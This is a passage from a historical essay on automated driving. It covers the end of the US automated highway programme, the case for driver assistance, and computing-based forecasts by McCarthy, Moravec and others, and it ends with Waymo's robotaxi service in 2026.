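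State officials doubted that they could afford to build separate lanes, or persuade the public to give up existing ones. According to Thorpe and colleagues, a new lane in a congested city could cost $100 million per mile. Early studies for the programme estimated that automation could prevent 26 to 85 percent of crashes on urban Interstates. But these roads had only 5 percent of the country's fatal crashes, so even the highest estimate would reduce fatal crashes nationally by only about 4 percent.

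The department began to change its plans before the demonstration. In 1997 it proposed the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which would help carmakers introduce collision warnings and similar devices within a decade. The consortium responded slowly, suggesting early uses such as automatic snowploughs and buses that could park themselves precisely at a kerb. In December the department announced that it would withdraw its funding, the last of which would end in September 1998. The 1991 act had expired, causing a temporary shortage of money that hastened the decision.

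Thorpe and colleagues, who had taken part in the programme, wrote that it was on schedule and within budget, and blamed its end on "politics and funding priorities". The Transportation Research Board agreed with ending it. Its committee thought that nobody could have settled the technical, legal and political questions in seven years. It also criticised the department for asking one consortium to both evaluate and promote automated highways, and found that the consortium tended to emphasise favourable results. But the committee reviewed the programme rather than the technology, so its verdict is little evidence of how well the cars drove.

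### Why carmakers chose driver assistance

Driver assistance could make use of perception that was far too unreliable for a driverless car. Suppose an attentive driver misses one in 1,000 drifts out of the lane, and a warning system misses one in 20. If their failures are independent, both miss the same drift once in 20,000. A car that steered itself with the same vision system and no driver watching would miss one in 20.

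An assistance system can also fail without much harm. If a low sun hides the lane markings, a warning system can switch itself off, and the driver carries on as before. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead by adjusting speed, leaves the driver steering and watching the road. If it misses a stationary car, the driver can brake. In a car that drives itself, a passenger reading a newspaper would first have to look up and understand the situation, and if that takes 5 seconds at 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres.

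Assistance systems also had problems, especially false alarms. If a driver really drifts out of the lane once every 5,000 kilometres and the system gives a false warning every 50, then 99 percent of warnings are false, and the driver will probably start to ignore them. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute planned to have RALPH silently record how several people normally drove, so that engineers could set the warning threshold to avoid false alarms. Dyna-Vision reports relatively many false alarms from the radar that the Munich group combined with cameras in 2000, when it used VaMP to test adaptive cruise control. False alarms are more serious when the system controls the brakes, because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash.

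The safety argument depends on the driver paying attention, which becomes less likely as the system does more. The Transportation Research Board noted that adaptive cruise control combined with automatic lane-keeping would leave the driver so little to do that most people regarded the combination as the start of full automation. One of the programme's early studies warned that drivers must not be allowed to relax completely. PATH's platoons avoided the problem by locking the driver out of the controls, because human reactions were too slow for the small gaps between vehicles.

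Pomerleau and Jochem founded a company, AssistWare Technology, to sell a version of RALPH that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they were leaving their lane.

### Liability, cost and technical limits

Liability gave carmakers another reason to keep a driver in charge. Thorpe and colleagues estimated that drivers were at least partly to blame for 90 percent of accidents, so motorists and their insurers mostly sued one another. If the car was driving, they could sue its maker instead. If a company had a million automated cars on the road, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, accidents involving them would kill 150 people a year at the death rate for human drivers. If the cars were twice as safe, 75 would die, but the company could be sued over every death, so making the roads safer could still be bad for its business.

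Cost mattered too, but it was falling quickly. The processors the Munich group adopted in 1995 were ten times as powerful as its earlier ones, and the group needed only a fifth as many for the same performance.

Technical limits alone ruled out driverless use of camera-guided cars in the 1990s. Even with free computers and full legal protection, VaMP would still have needed a person for construction sites, lane changes, and spotting obstacles at high speed. Liability and cost help explain why carmakers did not spend more on removing these limits. They also made the lack of proof more serious, because a company could not easily estimate its legal risk without knowing how often its cars would crash.

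Platoons followed magnets, which was much easier than finding a road by camera, and barriers could keep out many obstacles. Designers still had to show that the system could cope with breakdowns and faults, but even a reliable platoon would have had nowhere to drive until a state set aside a lane.

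## Estimating how long it would take

Many people who worked on automated driving gave dates for their predictions, but they were often predicting different things. Some forecasts were about the price of a computer, others about the speed of a test vehicle, and few about a car that could drive anywhere with nobody on board.

Sviden (1987), in *A Delphi Panel-Derived Scenario on Road Transport Informatics Evolution*, asked a panel of professionals, researchers and generalists when they expected various road systems to arrive. Hans Moravec, who had moved from Stanford to Carnegie Mellon, gave dates for several generations of robots in *The Universal Robot* (1991).

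| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 1971 or earlier | Computers cheap enough for an automatic luxury car | In about 10 years |
| McCarthy | 1971 or earlier | Automation only doubles the price of a car | In 15 to 20 years |
| DARPA | 1983 | A vehicle drives on roads at 80 km/h | 1990 |
| Sviden's panel | 1987 | Cars keep their distance automatically on major motorways | 2000 |
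| US Congress | 1991 | A fully automated road or test track | 1997 |
| Moravec | 1991 | General-purpose robots with roughly a reptile's brainpower | 2000 to 2010 |
| US Department of Transportation | 1994 | One automated highway system, chosen, built and tested | 2002 |

### What the dates rested on

A surviving copy of McCarthy's essay has a file date of August 1971. He forecast that the price of a suitable computer, then $400,000–800,000, would fall to a tenth of that in ten years. The forecast was good. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that by the mid-1980s a workstation of similar power cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the computer would be useless without a driving program, and McCarthy gave no date for the program.

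McCarthy also thought that computers would have to run 1,000 times longer between failures, and estimated that this would take 10 to 15 years. In notes added in 1995, he judged that they were "about there now".

DARPA's planners scaled up from laboratory experiments. One university robot needed 15 minutes (900 seconds) of computing for every metre it drove down a corridor. At 60 km/h, a speed the plan used for its estimates, a vehicle covers 16.7 metres per second, so the computing would have to run about 15,000 times faster (900 × 16.7). If the robot's computer ran at 1 million instructions per second, the vehicle would need 15 billion per second, which is within DARPA's estimate of 10 to 100 billion.

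According to the National Research Council, DARPA's plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. DARPA's vehicle reached only 20 km/h, but Dickmanns's van had driven at 96 km/h in 1987, and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab II passed 80 km/h by 1991. By 1989 Dickmanns's Munich group was using 12 computers of 10 MIPS each, roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of the power DARPA had thought necessary. DARPA's date for reaching 80 km/h was therefore nearly right, but its reasoning was wrong, because engineers had found ways to follow a road without interpreting the whole scene. DARPA had also wanted the vehicle to recognise obstacles and landmarks, which neither of the fast vehicles did on its fastest runs.

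Sviden's panel did well at predicting automatic distance keeping, a modest product. Half of its members expected it by 2000, although 19 percent answered "never". Nedelea's *The Self-Driving Car Story Started Earlier Than You Think* reports that Mercedes introduced Distronic, a radar-based adaptive cruise control, in 1998. The panel also pictured cars travelling in close platoons, but carmakers did not go on to sell this feature. Its members were more divided about "automatic highway chauffeuring", which would let a driver work or take a short nap. Thirteen percent thought it would never come, and 79 percent expected it to succeed at least with commercial users.

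Other forecasts relied on analogy. In 1986 the computer scientist Klaus Haefner told the magazine of Germany's motoring club that computers had to replace unreliable human drivers. He pointed out that aircraft already took off and landed automatically, according to Zwischengas' *The car is stupid* (2016). McCarthy's 1995 notes contain a good answer. He thought aircraft were much easier to automate than cars because avoiding obstacles was "enormously easier to program".

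The official dates for automated highways depended on what counted as success. Nedelea, drawing on Smithsonian Magazine, reports that the 1991 law did not clearly define a fully automated highway system. The 1997 demonstration near San Diego could therefore meet the deadline without producing a highway the public could use. The 2002 date lapsed when the department withdrew its funding.

Pomerleau and Dickmanns predicted an order of events but gave no years, so the timing of their predictions is hard to assess. Pomerleau expected a "super cruise control" to come first. In *Vision for ground vehicles* (2002), Dickmanns expected driver assistance to dominate at first, while people gained experience and kept full responsibility. He thought phases of fully automatic driving might become affordable "in the long run", once the law had been clarified.

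The surviving forecasts are a biased sample of what people believed. An agency asking for money has to promise something by a date, while a researcher who expects nothing useful for 30 years has little reason to say so in print. Magazines also reprint bold predictions, as Zwischengas did with Haefner's 30 years later. Sviden's survey is better evidence because everyone answered the same questions and could choose "never". But only 31 of the 120 people he invited completed the second round, and he assumed that interest in the subject had influenced who took part. There were doubters, such as Rodney Schmidt, who in 1971 called hopes for a computer-driven car in ordinary traffic "groundless", but his verdict doesn't show how many others agreed.

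### Forecasting from computing power

Some researchers tried to calculate a date instead of guessing one. They estimated how much computing a task needed, compared it with what was available, and worked out how long the growth of computing would take to close the gap:

years to wait = years per tenfold gain × log₁₀(computing needed ÷ computing available)

Dickmanns expected microprocessors to become about ten times more powerful every four to five years. At that rate, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 12 to 15 years. In 2002 he did not expect the 100- to 1,000-fold gain needed for colour and texture before about 2010. His rate puts the 100-fold gain between 2010 and 2012 and the 1,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2017, so the 2010 date fits only the lower end of the range.

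The growth rate of computing power was easier to estimate than the amount of computing that vision needs. McCarthy and his former doctoral student Moravec disagreed about that amount for decades.

### McCarthy against Moravec

McCarthy thought a PDP-10 was powerful enough to drive a car. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec argued that the PDP-10 fell far short of human vision. A simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness from each point, took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of a million points, about 16 times as many, would take about 160 seconds.

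For the human side, he assumed that the brain's visual areas do as much work for their thickness as the nerve layers in the eye. They are about 1,000 times as thick as the layer that performs one simple operation, and people can process about ten images per second:

1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 operations per second

10,000 × 160 seconds = 1,600,000

The PDP-10 was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He thought electronics could close the gap within a decade.

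McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), argued that if speed were the only obstacle, a slow computer should still be able to see, just slowly. By Moravec's figures, all 1,000 operations on one picture would take 1,000 × 160 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate the solution. McCarthy also called it "simply false" that researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even on a computer a billion times faster.

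This was a strong objection to the claim that researchers lacked only speed, but a weaker one to Moravec's more practical argument that people find good methods by trying many. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each picture can run about 200 tests a year. McCarthy partly accepted this argument, writing that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" a million-fold increase in computing power.

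McCarthy and Moravec were also talking about different programs. McCarthy meant the best one that anyone could ever write for a PDP-10, so the failure of existing programs could not disprove his claim. Moravec meant the ones that people were likely to write.

Moravec returned to the subject in *Caution! Robot Vehicle!* (1991), a chapter in a book honouring McCarthy. He argued that later experience with robots suggested McCarthy's estimate was too low by more than a few orders of magnitude.

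### The retina as a yardstick

Moravec's best-known version of the calculation uses only the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs performed similar operations. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes its output as a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images per second:

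1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take about 1,000 MIPS, or 1,000 times the speed of a PDP-10, which ran at about 1 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

The figure for the retina could be too high or too low for driving. A car may need less computing power, because a program can ignore most of the picture, as the Munich van's did. But it may also need more, because the retina only detects edges and movement, and a driver also has to recognise the objects they belong to.

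The cars of the 1990s suggest that motorway driving needed less computing power. According to Moravec's 2004 account, computers of about 100 MIPS, a tenth of his figure for a retina, made long, fast drives possible. In 1992, Reece estimated that examining everything around a car would take 10²⁰ operations per second, though his program cut this by 9 to 12 orders of magnitude. The original figure is a million times Moravec's figure for an entire brain and 10¹⁴ times the power of a PDP-10. At Dickmanns's rate, computers would take 56 to 70 years to improve by that last factor. Experts who agreed on how fast computers were improving could therefore still disagree by decades about when they would be fast enough.

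### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec kept a record of his own forecasts for a computer powerful enough for a robot with human-level intelligence.

| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion | In about 20 years, as a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 |
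| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

Over about 25 years, the predicted date slipped by more than 40 years. The forecasts are not strictly comparable, since the first assumed a crash programme costing billions and the last assumed a personal computer. Moravec also raised his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 100.

The forecast from the late 1970s is the most informative because the hardware it called for arrived on time. By 1998 the largest supercomputers could perform a few trillion operations per second, more than Moravec had originally thought a human-level robot would need, but no such robot appeared. Moravec's explanation was that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine for this, and robotics laboratories had indeed worked with about 1 MIPS until 1990. McCarthy could have answered that nobody had the necessary program. Moravec himself later allowed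 extra time, and his *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050, about 20 years after he expected the necessary computer to be affordable.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec also suggested why so many people had underestimated vision. Early AI programs proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. When researchers attached cameras and arms to the same computers around 1970, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In a later example from *The Universal Robot*, two chess computers built at Carnegie Mellon ranked among the world's top 100 players when a person typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

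Moravec concluded that reasoning is, "in an absolute sense", much easier than perceiving and acting. Writers now use the term Moravec's paradox for the idea that tasks people find easy can be the hardest for machines.

His argument for it was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People overlook these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it. They thought it was difficult, and therefore impressive in a machine, because they had no better reasoner to compare themselves with.

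The history of automated driving partly supports the claim. Programs that chose manoeuvres worked reasonably well in simulators, while programs that had to find a dirty road in low sun often failed. But there are exceptions. Staying in a motorway lane is easy for people, and a dozen small processors were enough to do it in 1987. Working out who goes first at a crossroads is also easy for people, yet Reece and Shafer needed a long list of rules for it. The paradox is less convincing if people remember the striking contrasts and forget the tasks that are easy or hard for both people and machines.

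The evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because the age of a skill depends on how one describes it. Driving is much newer than chess. A supporter can reply that driving relies on ancient abilities such as judging distance, but language is also recent by evolutionary standards, and programmers found it very hard. If the age of a task becomes clear only after someone has tried to program it, the argument explains failures better than it predicts them. McCarthy had raised a related objection in 1976, pointing out that engineers can build things that evolution could not have reached. A method that took animals a very long time to evolve might still have a simple artificial substitute, such as the laser scanner, which measures distance without any of the processing that eyes require.

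The later success of trained programs prompted another objection to Moravec's paradox. People cannot explain how they recognise a pedestrian, so they could not write the rules for it, but they can label thousands of pictures for a program to learn from. On this view, the paradox described the limits of hand-written programs, and perception seemed harder than reasoning only because people understood it less. But training also took enormous amounts of computing, as Moravec had expected, so its success does not settle the matter.

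### From the desert to city streets

Nedelea reports that none of the 15 vehicles finished DARPA's first Grand Challenge, a desert race held in 2004. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about 12 of the 229 kilometres. A year later, five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles drove around a mock town, and the winner, from Carnegie Mellon, averaged about 23 km/h.

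In 2010 Dickmanns called the cars' reliance on satellite navigation a step backwards, according to Lifehacker. But the challenges led fairly directly to a service, through the project that Google started in 2009 and turned into the company Waymo in 2016.

By September 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. The German version of the post, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), cites Bloomberg estimates totalling at least 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could now book a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Later that month, it added almost 650 square kilometres to its service areas in and around five cities (Lambert,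 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The best official figures come from California's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites them in reporting 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of the distance they drove. McCarthy had described a car's ability to travel empty as a convenience and expected automatic cars to need less road space, but empty trips add traffic.

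The number of rides measures use rather than safety, but it shows that a fleet can now drive far enough for its safety to be measured directly. If the average ride were 8 kilometres and the cars drove as far empty as with passengers, the fleet would cover about 24 million kilometres a month in California alone, or the length of VaMP's whole journey to Denmark and back about every three minutes. At that rate, it would reach 300 million kilometres in about a year. Driving that far without a death would show that the cars were at least as safe as the average American driver of the 1990s.

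The most successful driverless service still had serious limits. In November 2026 InsideEVs reported that Waymo was recalling its robotaxis because they handled human instructions poorly. McCarthy had foreseen this kind of problem and thought police would need a digital way to direct automatic cars. InsideEVs also reported that Waymo had taken its cars off all American highways after a ban in California. Dickmanns had started on this kind of road because it seemed the simplest place to drive.

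### What changed after the 1990s

Detailed maps give a car the expected positions of lanes, junctions and traffic lights before its sensors detect them. Maps and laser scanners together reduce the work that Dickmanns's cars had to do with cameras alone.

Much of the remaining improvement comes from training. Pomerleau's short training runs would almost never have included a box in the road. If one appears every 10,000 kilometres, a fleet that drives 24 million kilometres a month will meet about 2,400 a month, and engineers can use recordings of them to train and test the program. Training on this scale needs computers that did not exist in the 1990s. If Dickmanns's growth rate had held from 2002 to 2026, processors would have become 60,000 to 1 million times more powerful.

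Written rules remain useful where people want a firm limit, such as refusing trips outside a service area or keeping the car off highways. Engineers can also use rules to check a trained program's output, for example by rejecting any path that crosses a red light. That check still depends on the perception system to detect the light's colour.

### Which forecasts were right

McCarthy was right that the programs would take longest and that nobody could say how long. His confidence in the PDP-10 is harder to judge, because small computers were enough for following a lane, but nobody has come close to building his automatic chauffeur on a computer that small.

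Moravec was right that much faster computers would matter, and his description of how robots would learn was more accurate than his dates. In 1998 he expected large computers at a factory to process big sets of training examples under human supervision, with the results then going into many robots with smaller computers. Driverless fleets now work much like this. But the general-purpose robots he expected between 2000 and 2010, which were to clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients, did not arrive in that decade.

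Dickmanns correctly expected driver assistance to come first. He also expected drivers to be able to choose when to hand control to the car. Instead, the first large driverless service ran taxis, and Nedelea notes that the cars people can buy are still not legally self-driving.

Schmidt's pessimism held up for more than 40 years. Nobody wrote down all the common-sense knowledge he thought a car would need. Companies got around part of the problem by training programs on examples and another part by choosing where their cars would drive.
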